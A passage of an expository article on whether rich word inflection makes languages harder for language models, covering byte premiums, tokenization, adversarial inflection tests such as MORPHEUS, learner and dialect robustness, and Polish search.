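The remaining explanation was the amount of training data, adjusted for each language's byte premium. The premium is the number of bytes a text takes in that language divided by the number the same content takes in English. In UTF-8, the standard text encoding, a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and an English letter takes one. "From our houses" takes 15 bytes, including the spaces. The Russian *из наших домов* takes 26, for a premium of 1.73, and the Turkish *evlerimizden* takes 12, for a premium of 0.8. Premiums for whole languages come from long translated texts and go up to about 5.

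The example shows that a byte premium can have little to do with inflection. The premium matters for training because developers often measure text in bytes. If a language has a premium of 3, 10 megabytes of it hold as much content as about 3.3 megabytes of English. Measuring in tokens, as was done for the 1,989 models, has a similar flaw because of the token premium.

*Goldfish* (2024) describes separate models for 350 languages, each with up to 125 million parameters. To correct for unequal content, each model's amount of training text was multiplied by the language's byte premium, which is the number of bytes the language needs to express the same content relative to English. A language with a premium of 3 got 30 megabytes where English got 10. If unequal content caused the gap between agglutinative and fusional languages, the gap should be smaller in these models.

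Arnett and Bergen found an average perplexity of 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional languages, a difference of 8%. They report *t* = 1.180 and *p* = 0.077, call the difference not significant, and conclude that differences in the amount of data account for the gap. The two statistics are inconsistent, because with 137 degrees of freedom, *t* = 1.180 gives *p* = 0.24, while *p* = 0.077 requires *t* = 1.780. The reported *t* value most likely has one wrong digit. Poelman and colleagues quote both statistics without noting the inconsistency and base their criticism on *p* = 0.077.

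Neither value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If there were no gap, a difference this large would turn up in about one of 13 repetitions at *p* = 0.077, and in one of four at *p* = 0.24. The smaller value is a weak basis for saying that the gap has gone. The original abstract nevertheless states that no language is harder or easier to learn because of its morphological type. The conference version, Arnett and Bergen (2025), says a little more cautiously that no type has an intrinsic advantage or disadvantage.

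The explanation also requires agglutinative languages to have higher byte premiums than fusional ones. If the groups had the same premiums, correcting for them would help both equally. The evidence for this difference is borderline (*p* = 0.052).

### The objections

Poelman and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from these results why the gap shrank, because too much changed between the tests. Their corrected language counts are lower than the published ones.

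| | Alignment test | Tokenization quality test | Data size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 22 | 53 | 149 |
| Tokenizer vocabulary | 32,000 | 32,000 | 50,000 |
| Text used to build the tokenizer | 10,000 lines | 10,000 lines | 100 megabytes |

Only three languages appear in all three tests. The models in the data size test were also at least four times as large as the earlier ones. The gap may have shrunk because of the extra data, the larger vocabularies, the larger models or the different languages.

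Arnett and Bergen's inference that byte premiums explain the gap also has a statistical problem. It relies on the gap being significant in the older models and not in the newer ones, which doesn't show that the gap shrank. Suppose the gap was 12 points with a standard error of 5 before a change, and 9 points with a standard error of 5 after it. Only the first gap is significant, but the reduction is 3 points with a standard error of 7, which could easily be chance. Testing the reduction itself would require a comparable average gap for the older models, which the study doesn't give. Four of the newer models also had perplexities above 300, when most were between 110 and 140, and a few such values can distort both the averages and the test.

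Perplexities from different languages are not strictly comparable, since they depend on how the translator phrased the test text. Among 11 German translations of the Bible, the difficulty *d* had a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.076 among all 106 Bibles in 62 languages. Mielke and colleagues note that, by this measure, translation style accounts for less than half of the variance, but that is still a lot when judging whether an 8% difference between two groups is real.

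Poelman and colleagues also reject MorphScore as a test of alignment, because it checks only the boundary between the stem and the first ending. For Turkish *arabaları* "the cars" (as an object), the split *araba/ları* scores 1 although it leaves the plural and case endings joined. *Gathered* scores 1 even if the tokenizer cuts it into single letters. Agglutinative words have more boundaries between endings, and in most languages tokenizers miss these more often than the boundary after the stem. In Finnish words of three or more morphemes, a tokenizer found 37% of the boundaries after the stem and 20% of the others.

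Neither agglutinative nor fusional languages did consistently better when all boundaries were scored in 13 languages and extra cuts counted as errors. Among the agglutinative languages, Hungarian scored 56%, Turkish 47% and Finnish 25%, while the fusional languages ranged from 16% for Portuguese to 43% for Swedish. The result of 66.3% against 53.3% therefore does not rule out that alignment contributes to the gap.

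Correcting for byte premium may also hide some of the effect that the study set out to measure. Long words full of endings can take more bytes, so part of the premium may result from inflection. The size of that part depends on the language, and it is probably small for Russian, where the alphabet alone nearly doubles the number of bytes.

None of this shows that inflection does cause the gap. It leaves the explanation by data size plausible but unproved.

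### How many tokens can follow a token

Poelman and colleagues suggest another way in which inflection could make prediction harder. A model has to pick the next token, and this is harder if many tokens could come next. They measure the choice by accessor variety. For the tokens that follow a token *t*, it is

AV(*t*) = |{*t′* : *f*(*t*, *t′*) > 0}|

where *f*(*t*, *t′*) is the number of times *t′* comes directly after *t*. If the only tokens that follow *ev* inside a word are *ler*, *de* and *den*, its accessor variety is 3. They count neighbours on both sides, within words, and in samples of 1,000 neighbours so that frequent tokens do not get higher values just for being frequent.

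In the Parliament data, a Finnish token has an average of 7.14 different neighbours within words, compared with 2.12 for an English token. The Finnish neighbours are also more evenly distributed, scoring 37 against 16 for English on a scale where 100 means that all are equally common. Both differences should raise perplexity for Finnish, since a model choosing among *k* equally likely tokens with no other clue would have a perplexity of *k*.

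Many endings can follow *evlerimiz* "our houses", but a model can normally use the rest of the sentence, which often indicates the right one. Accessor variety is based only on adjacent tokens, and it excludes neighbours across word boundaries. English expresses "from" and "our" as separate words, so much of the variation that occurs inside words in Finnish or Turkish occurs between words in English. When Poelman and colleagues included these neighbours in a collection of web text, English scored 71.4 for evenness and Russian 71.6.

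The ranking also depends on the text. In the web text, average accessor variety within words was 5.74 for English and 14.49 for Finnish, but only 9.66 for Turkish, below Polish (10.47) and Russian (11.89). Poelman and colleagues did not compare accessor variety with measured perplexities, so nobody has yet shown that it predicts how well models do. It is a reasonable hypothesis about the mechanism, and it does not require sorting languages into types, which is an advantage.

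### Characters, bytes and words

The clearest experimental evidence that text units matter comes from translation. Wan's *Fairness in Representation for Multilingual NLP* (2022) trained the same small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, in all 30 directions between the six languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. For each direction, it used five amounts of data and represented the text as characters, bytes or words.

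Wan eliminated the statistically significant differences between the languages by representing text as characters or bytes. With words, differences appeared that followed the usual ranking of morphological complexity, with Arabic and Russian at the rich end and Chinese at the poor end. The languages and the network were the same, so the representation must have produced the differences, as the sparsity argument predicts for whole words.

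Wan's evidence is too limited to support the conclusion that no language can be intrinsically hard, because the study covers only six languages, none of them agglutinative, and its result is that it found no significant difference. The study also does not show how a system performs with the tokens that commercial models use, which are longer than characters and shorter than most inflected words. The strong correlation for byte-pair tokens in *Morphology Matters* is more relevant to that question, although it comes from an older kind of network and a small text.

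Shani and colleagues call morphology an "interaction effect", meaning that its influence depends on the rest of the system. They describe three ways it can lower performance. A tokenizer may split morphemes, so that the model cannot recognise the same ending in different words. It may also produce more tokens for the same text, so a fixed training budget covers less text. Finally, the many forms of each word leave fewer training examples of each form, especially if the language has a small share of a multilingual vocabulary. They attribute most of the gap to design because developers can change the tokenizer and the budget.

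This is a fair reading of *Morphology Matters* and of Wan's experiments. But the survey also relies on Arnett and Bergen for its claim that morphology is a weak predictor once the data are equal, and its discussion of morphology does not address the objections to that study. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) instead leaves open whether models can learn all languages equally well, and notes that the tokenization properties blamed for the gap are closely tied to morphology.

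Attributing the gap to "design, not inflection" can mislead. If a standard tokenizer works worse on Finnish because Finnish words have many endings, the tokenizer's design and Finnish inflection cause the gap together. Changing either would remove the gap, but only the design can be changed. Finnish is probably not inherently harder for models to learn, but current systems may still serve Finnish speakers worse because of their grammar.

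Data may still matter more than both. In a test with invented words, *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) found that the size of a language's community predicted model accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Poelman and colleagues describe the core of an experiment that would isolate the effect of byte premium. For each language, a researcher trains two models with the same tokenizer and architecture and tests them on the same text. One model gets 10 megabytes of training text and the other gets 10 megabytes times the byte premium. If Δ is the average gap between agglutinative and fusional languages, the quantity to test is

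*t* = (Δ_before − Δ_after) / *S*

where *S* is the standard error of the reduction. A large value would show that the extra data narrowed the gap, which the existing studies have not shown.

To test the other explanations, the researcher would also vary the tokenizer, using a standard one and one that cuts at morpheme boundaries. With two amounts of data, each language needs four models. If unequal content is the cause, the extra data should shrink the gap with either tokenizer. If bad splitting is the cause, the morpheme-based tokenizer should shrink the gap with either amount of data. If the two causes interact, as Shani and colleagues propose, the benefit of one change would depend on the other.

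The choice of languages matters as much as the number of models. Finnish and Turkish combine rich inflection with Latin letters, and Russian combines it with Cyrillic. Khmer has little inflection but a script that tokenizers tend to split into many tokens, and Vietnamese has little inflection and uses Latin letters with many diacritics. A sample like this keeps differences in inflection from lining up with differences in script. The researcher should also measure inflectional richness on a scale instead of dividing languages into rich and poor groups.

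Models must be trained from scratch for this comparison, because altering a trained model can give a different result. An earlier study removed token position information from trained models and found that performance fell less for richly inflected languages. *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) trained tokenizers and models from scratch with and without that information, and found no clear link between rich inflection and the effect of removing it.

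Perplexity is adequate for comparing two models on the same text in the same language, provided that the researcher converts it to bits per character when the tokenizers differ, but not for measuring the gap that remains between languages. To measure that gap, researchers would have to test the models on the same professionally translated questions. Even then, the gap would also reflect translation quality, word order and every other difference between the languages, so it would be an upper limit on the harm done by inflection.

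An artificial language would give a cleaner result. A program could rewrite English so that prepositions, possessives and plurals become endings, turning "from our houses" into a single word built like the Turkish *evlerimizden*. Both versions would have the same content, script and amount of text, so any difference in a model's answers would come from packing grammar into words. Invented endings would be more regular than real ones, so the experiment would test sparsity and splitting but not irregularity. The parallel text could be as large as the English original, whereas existing collections of the same text in many natural languages, such as the Bible and the Parliament speeches, are far too small to train a model of commercial size.

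## How systems respond to wrong or non-standard word endings

Researchers can test how a system handles word endings by changing the endings in its input, which takes much less computing than training new models. The language, script, training text and model stay the same, so any change in the output comes from the endings. This experiment measures how well the system handles the endings that learners and dialect speakers use, but not how well it handles correct Turkish.

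Learners usually produce unexpected word endings by mistake, but dialect speakers use endings that are normal in their dialect. Examples are "The folks was there" in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and "He want to see how we talk" in Colloquial Singapore English.

### How MORPHEUS works

Tan and colleagues wrote MORPHEUS, a program that searches for the word endings that most harm a system's performance. One of their reasons for writing it was a wrongful arrest in 2017 that followed a mistranslated social media post. (The 2026 tokenizer paper *Morpheus* is a different work.)

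MORPHEUS measures harm by the system's loss, which is −ln *p* if the system gives the correct answer a probability of *p*. It goes through the sentence from left to right and, at each noun, verb or adjective, runs the system with each of the word's other forms. It keeps the form that raises the loss most, or the original if no other form raises it, before moving to the next word. Earlier changes stay in place. The new form must be the same part of speech, so the noun *duck* can become *ducks* but not *ducking*. The program stops when the system's score reaches zero, and if the first pass doesn't achieve this, it makes a second pass from the end of the sentence to the beginning.

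In the study, a system answered the question "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" with "2018". After MORPHEUS changed the question to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", the system returned "no answer". The table uses invented probabilities to show how the search could arrive at the changed question.

| Word | Probability of "2018" with other forms | Form kept | Loss so far |
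|---|---|---|---|
| (original question) | 0.90 | | 0.11 |
| is | are 0.70, was 0.85 | are | 0.36 |
| suspended | suspending 0.72 | suspended | 0.36 |
| team | teams 0.75 | team | 0.36 |
| scheduled | schedule 0.45, schedules 0.50 | schedule | 0.80 |
| return | returned 0.20, returns 0.30 | returned | 1.61 |

If five words in a question each had five forms, there would be 3,125 possible versions of the question, but one pass of the search tries at most 20 changes. This saves time but can miss the most harmful combination. The search is more effective when it keeps earlier changes in place. One question answering system's score fell from 88.52 to 69.47 when the changes built on each other, but only to 74.38 when the program chose each form independently.

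### Results on English input

Tan and colleagues compared systems by relative decrease, the share of the original score that a system loses:

*d*ᵣ = (original score − score on altered input) / original score

The question answering tests used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the English-French translation tests used 3,003 news sentences. A baseline test gave every noun, verb and adjective a random form. The results date from 2020, and much stronger systems have since replaced the ones in the table. BERT is a language model from Google, and ConvS2S and Transformer-big are translation systems. The BERT scores are F1 on questions that have an answer, and the translation scores are BLEU.

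| System | Original | Random endings | MORPHEUS | Relative decrease with MORPHEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on SQuAD 1.1 | 93.14 | 90.90 | 82.79 | 11.1% |
| BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 81.19 | 74.13 | 57.47 | 29.2% |
| ConvS2S | 40.83 | 27.72 | 17.31 | 57.6% |
| Transformer-big | 43.16 | 30.41 | 20.57 | 52.3% |

For Transformer-big, the study reports a relative decrease of 56.25%, but its own scores give 22.59/43.16, or 52.3%.

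Random endings alone caused 30% of the drop for BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 and 56% of the drop for Transformer-big, so the translation systems were fragile even without a targeted search. Some of their output was unrelated to the input. When MORPHEUS changed "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox News" to "Foxes News" in a sentence about Israeli warplanes, Transformer-big wrote that Nicolas Sarkozy had travelled to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For about 1.4% of the test sentences, it copied the English instead of translating it. Tan and colleagues think this happened because the system used one set of byte-pair tokens for both languages.

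The two BERT models may differ because of their training questions. Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in the passage, so a model trained on it only has to find the right stretch of text. SQuAD 2.0 adds 50,000 questions without an answer, so a model trained on it must also decide whether to reply "no answer". Tan and colleagues suggest that this option makes the second model more sensitive to variation in the question. A small change that would still lead the first model to the right text can make the second reply "no answer". They did not test this explanation, but it fits the results.

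Averaging over all questions partly hides this drift. The relative decrease for BERT was 29.2% on answerable questions but 17.5% when unanswerable ones were included, probably because a model that leans towards "no answer" does little worse on questions where "no answer" is correct. The average would therefore understate the effect on a user with an answerable question.

MORPHEUS tends to choose plural nouns and *-ing* forms, which are uncommon in the original questions. Tan and colleagues infer that the models fail when a form is rare in its context. This resembles the sparsity argument, and it would explain why brief further training on altered sentences made the models much more robust.

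### The limits of a worst-case search

MORPHEUS searches for the word endings that most reduce one particular system's score. When it targeted BERT, BERT's score fell from 81.19 to 57.47. When Tan and colleagues gave BERT the questions that MORPHEUS had found for an older system, the score fell only to 72.21, close to the 74.13 for random endings. These smaller drops are probably nearer to what learners experience, because learners do not adapt their mistakes to a model. Even the random baseline is harsh, since few writers choose the ending of every noun, verb and adjective at random.

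Tan and colleagues also asked crowd workers who could have written the altered sentences, using 130 from each task that had caused large drops in performance. Native speakers of US English attributed 43% of the questions to an experienced second-language speaker, 32% to a beginner and 12% to a native speaker, and thought that no human would have written the other 14%. Workers recruited without regard to their native language thought this of 6%. Nearly half of the implausible sentences had *am* or *been* in place of *is* or *are*. The ratings may be too generous, because the questionnaire suggested that a learner might have written the sentence.

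The test also covers only English, where word order shows who did what to whom, so a wrong ending rarely changes that meaning. In Russian and Turkish, case endings convey much of this information.

### Eleven source languages

Jayanthi and Pratapa (2021), in *A Study of Morphological Robustness of Neural Machine Translation*, extended the test to translation into English from 11 languages. They took inflected forms from UniMorph, a collection of inflection tables, and used a program trained on those tables to produce forms for missing words. Their search is simpler than the original: it makes 50 versions of each sentence with randomly chosen forms and keeps the one whose translation has the lowest chrF score.

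The table gives their results for systems they trained on TED talk transcripts. They measured morphological richness as the number of dictionary words divided by the number of forms in UniMorph. The table shows the inverse, forms per dictionary word.

| Source language | Training sentences | Forms per word | BLEU, original | BLEU, altered | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 211,000 | 23 | 40.06 | 33.94 | 1.56 |
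| Russian | 208,000 | 13 | 25.64 | 11.70 | 1.03 |
| Turkish | 182,000 | 63 | 27.77 | 18.90 | 1.43 |
| German | 168,000 | 5 | 34.15 | 31.29 | 1.82 |
| Ukrainian | 108,000 | 10 | 25.83 | 25.66 | 2.96 |
| Czech | 103,000 | 14 | 29.35 | 26.58 | 2.11 |
| Swedish | 56,000 | 6 | 36.93 | 36.84 | 3.48 |
| Lithuanian | 41,000 | 20 | 18.88 | 18.82 | 3.42 |
| Slovenian | 19,000 | 9 | 11.53 | 10.48 | 3.23 |
| Georgian | 13,000 | 18 | 5.83 | 4.92 | 2.49 |
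| Estonian | 10,000 | 38 | 6.68 | 6.53 | 4.72 |

BLEU fell by 54% for Russian and 8% for German, but the search changed a median of five words per sentence in Russian and at most one in every other language, so the gap does not show that Russian speakers got a far more fragile system. The number of words the search could change depended mainly on the size of the UniMorph tables. It altered few sentences in Swedish, Lithuanian, Ukrainian and Estonian, so the tiny drops in those languages are not evidence of robustness.

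A lower BLEU score may not mean the translation is wrong, because changing an ending can change the meaning of the source sentence. *Trener polnost'yu podderzhal igroka* means "The coach fully supported the player". The search moved the object ending from the player to the coach, giving *Trenera polnost'yu podderzhal igrok*. The system correctly translated this as "The coach was fully supported by the player". The translation still scores lower on BLEU because the reference translation has the player receiving the support.

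### The noise ratio

To allow for such cases, Jayanthi and Pratapa used the noise ratio, which compares the change in the translation with the change in the source:

NR = (100 − BLEU(*t*, *t′*)) / (100 − BLEU(*s*, *s′*))

Here *s* and *s′* are the original and altered sentences, and *t* and *t′* are their translations. If the two source sentences have a BLEU score of 60 against each other and the two translations have a score of 40, the ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. A ratio of about 1 means the translation changed as much as the source, which Jayanthi and Pratapa consider ideal. By this measure, the Russian system is the most robust in the table despite its large drop in BLEU.

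That conclusion is less certain than it seems, because neither distance can exceed 100. If the altered source has a BLEU score of only 10 against the original, the ratio cannot exceed 100/90, or 1.11, even if the two translations have nothing in common. Heavy editing therefore pushes the ratio down towards 1, and the Russian sentences had by far the most edits. One edited sentence about an extraordinary grandfather was translated as "My grandfather is incredibly harmful". Jayanthi and Pratapa also measured how often the translation stayed exactly the same as the number of edits rose. This share generally fell quickly towards zero but stayed higher for Russian, which gives their interpretation some independent support.

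In this study, the amount of training data predicted the noise ratio, but morphological richness did not. The figures in the table imply that the ratio has a rank correlation of −0.83 with the number of training sentences and −0.11 with the number of forms per word. Turkish has the most forms per word but the second-lowest ratio. Estonian also has many forms, but it has the least data and the highest ratio. This agrees with other evidence that data matters more than grammar. However, the study compared only 11 languages, with very different numbers of edits. Because the output was always English, it tested how systems read inflected words, not how they produce them.

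### Sentences by real learners

Jayanthi and Pratapa also used German and Russian texts that learners had written and experts had corrected. They made two versions of each text, one with all the corrections and one that kept only the errors in word endings. They translated both with strong existing systems and used BLEU to measure how closely the two translations matched. The score would be 100 if the errors had no effect on the translation. It was 85.77 for Russian and 89.60 for German.

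This effect is much milder than the one the search produced. With altered news sentences, the same systems' scores had fallen from 38.33 to 18.50 for Russian and from 48.40 to 33.43 for German. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because the learner test uses the system's own translation as the reference and so measures whether the output changes rather than whether it is good. A sentence without wrong endings also scores 100 automatically, so the result depends on how many errors the learners made. But when Jayanthi and Pratapa read some of the translations, they found most of the changes were justified.

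More recent translation systems also cope fairly well with a single error. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) tested four of them on European Parliament speeches, translating from English into four languages and from French into Spanish. They scored the output with COMET, a neural network that predicts human ratings of translations. One noun wrongly made singular or plural lowered the score by 0.3 to 1.1 points, from a starting level mostly between 70 and 80. MORPHEUS, which can change many words in a sentence, lowered it by 2.6 to 5.1 points.

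Issam and colleagues also examined how the systems handle the errors. The encoder, the part of the network that reads the source sentence, processes each word in a series of layers. For every layer, they trained a small classifier to tell from the encoder's numbers whether a word was wrong. The classifiers generally became more accurate over the first half of the layers. Across the layers, the numbers for the wrong word also tended to move closer to those for the correct word. The researchers conclude that the encoder first detects an error and then corrects it. Part of the convergence must come from the shared context, because the two words appear in otherwise identical sentences.

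Errors in noun number were easier to detect in French than in English, with a best F1 of 0.84 compared with about 0.5. Issam and colleagues attribute this to agreement. In *les maison*, a mistake for *les maisons* "the houses", the plural article shows that the noun should be plural, whereas English "the" is the same in singular and plural. The errors also lowered scores less in French, by 0.3 to 0.6 points compared with 0.4 to 1.1 in English. Rich inflection may protect a sentence against a single wrong ending because other words repeat the same information, which could partly explain why morphological richness did not predict fragility.

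### Language models and simulated learner English

Large language models released since 2024 still do worse on learner and dialect input, but most tests change far more than word endings. Their scores drop most on simulated learner English.

*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite six sets of English test questions in 18 dialects and 20 learner varieties. The learner varieties combine ten first languages with two levels of proficiency. To create them, the program replaced difficult words, removed advanced grammar and added errors typical of speakers of the first language. This produced *fishs* for *fish* and "twice as many car". Across seven models, learner English lowered accuracy by an average of 10.9 percentage points on knowledge questions and 22.6 points on reasoning questions. Dialects lowered it by an average of 1.3 and 4.7 points respectively.

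These figures probably overstate the effect on real learners. The largest drops, of more than 40 points, occurred on WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers. A model that merely failed to understand the questions should score about 50% by guessing, but on the versions for beginners, all seven models averaged between 38.5% and 47.3%. The rewriting may have removed or reversed the clues, or the models may have replied in a form that the scoring did not accept. Human annotators also found that about one in six of the changes approved by the program's automatic check altered the meaning. In one rewritten problem, Joe has "twice many car Robert", without either *as*.

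Learners whose first language was Arabic or Turkish got some of the lowest scores, while those whose first language was French or Italian got some of the highest. So speakers of richly inflected languages can be at a disadvantage even when they use English. Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the small share of Arabic and Turkish in training text. But the questions were in English, and scores also tended to be lower for first languages that are harder for English speakers to learn, so the kinds of errors learners make may matter as much as the training data.

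*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same rewriting program to test newer models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the accuracy of ChatGPT-5.2 fell from 85.7% to between 68.8% (simulated Arabic speakers) and 73.7% (simulated French speakers). Severe typing errors in standard English lowered it only to 80.8%. On a test of following instructions, typing errors did more harm, lowering the score by 26 points, compared with 14 for learner English. Such input evidently still affects newer models, but the doubts about the rewritten questions apply here too. The study also simulated only beginners, for whom the effect should be greatest.

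*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) found that grammar mattered much less in a test based on real requests. The researchers took requests for writing help that Chinese-speaking users had sent to chatbots and had a language model translate them into English of varying quality. Content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and formatting) were each set separately at a level from 1 to 4. The researchers gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 models with public weights, and another model rated the replies on a five-point scale.

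A one-level increase on a single dimension was associated with an improvement of 0.04 to 0.14 points, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size. Content and mechanics mattered more than vocabulary and grammar. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings, better grammar was even associated with slightly worse replies. The models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their own text, but poorly organised requests tended to get poorly organised replies.

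These results suggest that a wrong ending does little harm when the request is otherwise clear, but the evidence is indirect because grammar here includes sentence construction as well as endings. The ratings also correlated only moderately (0.55) with human judgements, and Chinese has very little inflection. Zhou and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to speakers of morphologically rich languages, who may make different mistakes in English.

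### Dialect speakers

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite 1,216 questions on programming, mathematics, logic and planning in their dialect. Other AAVE speakers checked that the rewritten questions sounded natural, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that no information was lost.

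Nearly every model did significantly worse on the AAVE versions. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 81.0%, and the reasoning model o1 from 89.2% to 86.6%. Most of GPT-4o's drop, about 9 of the 11.6 points, came from the 240 planning questions, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When Lin and colleagues asked it to work step by step, its overall gap shrank to 4.3 points.

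To test whether grammar was the cause, they applied AAVE grammar rules to the standard questions. Accuracy fell further as they added more features, but never as far as with the questions that people had written. Part of the difference came from phrasing. For example, where the standard version asked the model to "encode the answer", an AAVE speaker had written "wrap it up". A test that changes only endings would therefore underestimate these models' difficulty with the dialect.

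*Lost in the Request* (2026) reports that dialect grammar also lowered the results of agents that search a person's email and carry out requests, on all three benchmarks. The loss remained when the agent had already found the right emails, so poor search was not the only cause. The study deliberately tested a worst case, using as many dialect features as the grammar allows. The model with the best results on standard requests was affected by variation in more conditions than any other model, so choosing a stronger model is not a reliable solution.

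Recordings of ordinary speech would be better evidence than rewritten questions, but they rarely come with answers that a researcher can mark right or wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses 100 excerpts from recorded conversations to test whether models can identify five grammatical features of the dialect and write a suitable next turn. Models that recognised the features did not reliably use them in their own turns. The study did not test how often the models would misunderstand questions from the same speakers.

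## Question answering in inflected languages

A user might ask in Polish where the pianist Artur Rubinstein was born: *Gdzie urodził się Artur Rubinstein?* A useful passage could read *Miejscem urodzenia Artura Rubinsteina jest Łódź*, "The birthplace of Artur Rubinstein is Łódź". The system has to find this passage, read it and write an answer. In a test, a scoring program compares the answer with a reference answer. Word endings can cause errors at each of these steps.

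### Finding the passage

Many search systems rank passages by the words they share with the question. The standard formula is BM25:

score = Σ idf(*t*) · *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b* · *L*/*L*ₐᵥ))

The sum runs over the words *t* in the question. *f* is the number of times *t* occurs in the passage, *L* is the length of the passage and *L*ₐᵥ is the average passage length. The constants *k* and *b* limit the effects of repetition and length. idf is large for words that occur in few passages, such as names.

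A word that is missing from the passage has an *f* of 0 and adds nothing to the score. The Polish question and passage above share no words, so the passage scores 0. Their English translations share *Artur* and *Rubinstein*, which are probably the most valuable words in the question. A stemmer, a program that removes endings before the comparison, can turn *Rubinsteina* into *Rubinstein*, but only if one exists for the language and handles names.

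Yang, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Multi-EuP*, reported very low retrieval scores for Polish. They searched 22,000 European Parliament speeches in 24 languages. The queries were the titles of 100 debates, professionally translated into each language. A speech was relevant if it came from the debate named in the query. Each query scored 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the first relevant speech, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores multiplied by 100. BM25's mean reciprocal rank was 62.79 with English titles and 4.80 with Polish ones.

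Neither inflection nor the lack of a tokenizer is enough to explain the Polish result. Yang and colleagues attribute it to inflection, including the inflection of names, and point out that their search software had no Polish tokenizer, so it split text only at spaces. But when Polish titles were used to search only Polish speeches, the score was 47.68, close to the average of 49.61 for all languages, although Polish had just as many word forms and still no tokenizer. Slovak has a similar grammar and also lacked a tokenizer, but it scored 12.35 in the mixed collection with far fewer speeches than Polish.

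A later test makes the Polish result look even less like an effect of grammar. In *Language Bias in Information Retrieval*, Yang, Jiang and Baldwin (2025) used a new version of the dataset and language-specific tools for word matching. Polish scored 39.9, the highest of the Slavic languages and above the overall average of 34.1. The table compares the two tests. The last column shows results for a neural search system that the researchers had trained to treat translations of a query alike.

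| Query language | Same-language speeches, 2023 | All speeches, 2023 | All speeches, 2025 | Neural search, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.8 | 62.8 | 87.6 | 48.4 |
| Danish | 45.5 | 16.2 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| Polish | 47.7 | 4.8 | 39.9 | 51.7 |
| Slovak | 44.5 | 12.4 | 30.9 | 50.6 |
| Hungarian | 40.0 | 7.5 | 22.9 | 50.2 |
| Finnish | 46.5 | 17.6 | 20.3 | 48.1 |

Danish has little inflection, but with word matching it scored about as low as Finnish and Hungarian in 2025. Word matching mostly finds speeches in the language of the query, so a language with few speeches in the collection scores low regardless of its grammar. English, German and French together make up more than half of the collection.

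A better test of inflection uses the same questions and passages in two languages. For *BEIR-PL*, Wojtasik, Shishkin and colleagues (2023) translated a set of English search benchmarks into Polish with Google Translate. They searched with BM25 and a Polish stemmer, then scored the top ten results using NDCG@10, a scale from 0 to 100 that gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. Scores were lower in Polish than in English on all 11 benchmarks they compared, averaging 35.7 against 42.4.

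The largest drops, of 9 to 13 points, occurred on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and DBpedia, which all rely on Wikipedia and contain many names. Either inflected names or mistranslated ones could explain these drops, since Wojtasik and colleagues found that Google Translate made errors particularly often in names. The difference of about 7 points is therefore an upper estimate of how much inflection harms word matching with a stemmer.

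### Searching by meaning

Neural search converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how similar their lists are to the question's. Because the model is trained to produce similar lists for matching questions and passages, it can connect *Artur Rubinstein* with *Artura Rubinsteina*, and even *urodził się* "was born" with *miejscem urodzenia* "birthplace", which a stemmer would probably miss.

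In *Parameter-Efficient Retrievers for Polish and European Languages*, Dadas, Poświata and colleagues (2026) found that every neural model they tested scored higher than BM25 across 41 Polish search tasks. BM25 scored 45.71, the smallest neural model (17 million parameters) scored 50.09, and the best scored 64.11. This shows that neural search helps Polish users, but not that it closes the gap with English, because the study used different tasks for English.

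In the Parliament test, neural search nearly eliminated the differences between English, Polish and Finnish, partly because the English score fell from 87.6 to 48.4. Users may still see different speeches depending on the language they search in, since the rank correlation between the top results for the same query in different languages averaged only about 0.1.

Word matching can still outperform neural search when a question repeats the wording of the text. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, Cengiz (2026) searched 82,508 articles of Polish law for the ones that answer questions from the entrance exams for legal traineeships. BM25, a word-matching method, ranked the right article first for 61.7% of the questions, compared with 52.3% for neural search. Reducing words to their dictionary forms did not improve the results.

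These questions suit word matching unusually well. Each one names the law it is about, as in *Zgodnie z Kodeksem karnym*, "According to the Criminal Code". The name is inflected here (its dictionary form is *Kodeks karny*), but an exam question usually shares other words with the article. Also, the neural model, multilingual-e5-large, scored 57.29 in the tests by Dadas and colleagues, almost 7 points below the best model.

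A system can also combine the two kinds of search, which seem to fail on different questions. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) reports Greek test scores of 0.585 for BM25, 0.667 for a neural model and 0.680 for the combination on the subjects the neural model was trained for. On other subjects, BM25 scored higher than the neural model, and the combination beat BM25 by 0.027.

Another approach gives the neural model information about grammar. *KinyaColBERT* (2025) describes a search model for Kinyarwanda, an agglutinative language of Rwanda. The model splits each word into its stem and affixes, then computes one list of numbers for each whole word in its context. It uses these lists to compare the question with the passage.

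A language model can still answer correctly after a failed search, because it may have learned the answer in training. In the legal test, the model chose the right option for 92.7% of the questions without any legal text and for 94.3% when given the correct article. But it named the correct article for only 47.0% of the questions without the text, compared with 70.3% with it. A multiple-choice score would therefore hide most of the harm of a failed search to a user who needs to know which law applies.

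### Reading the passage

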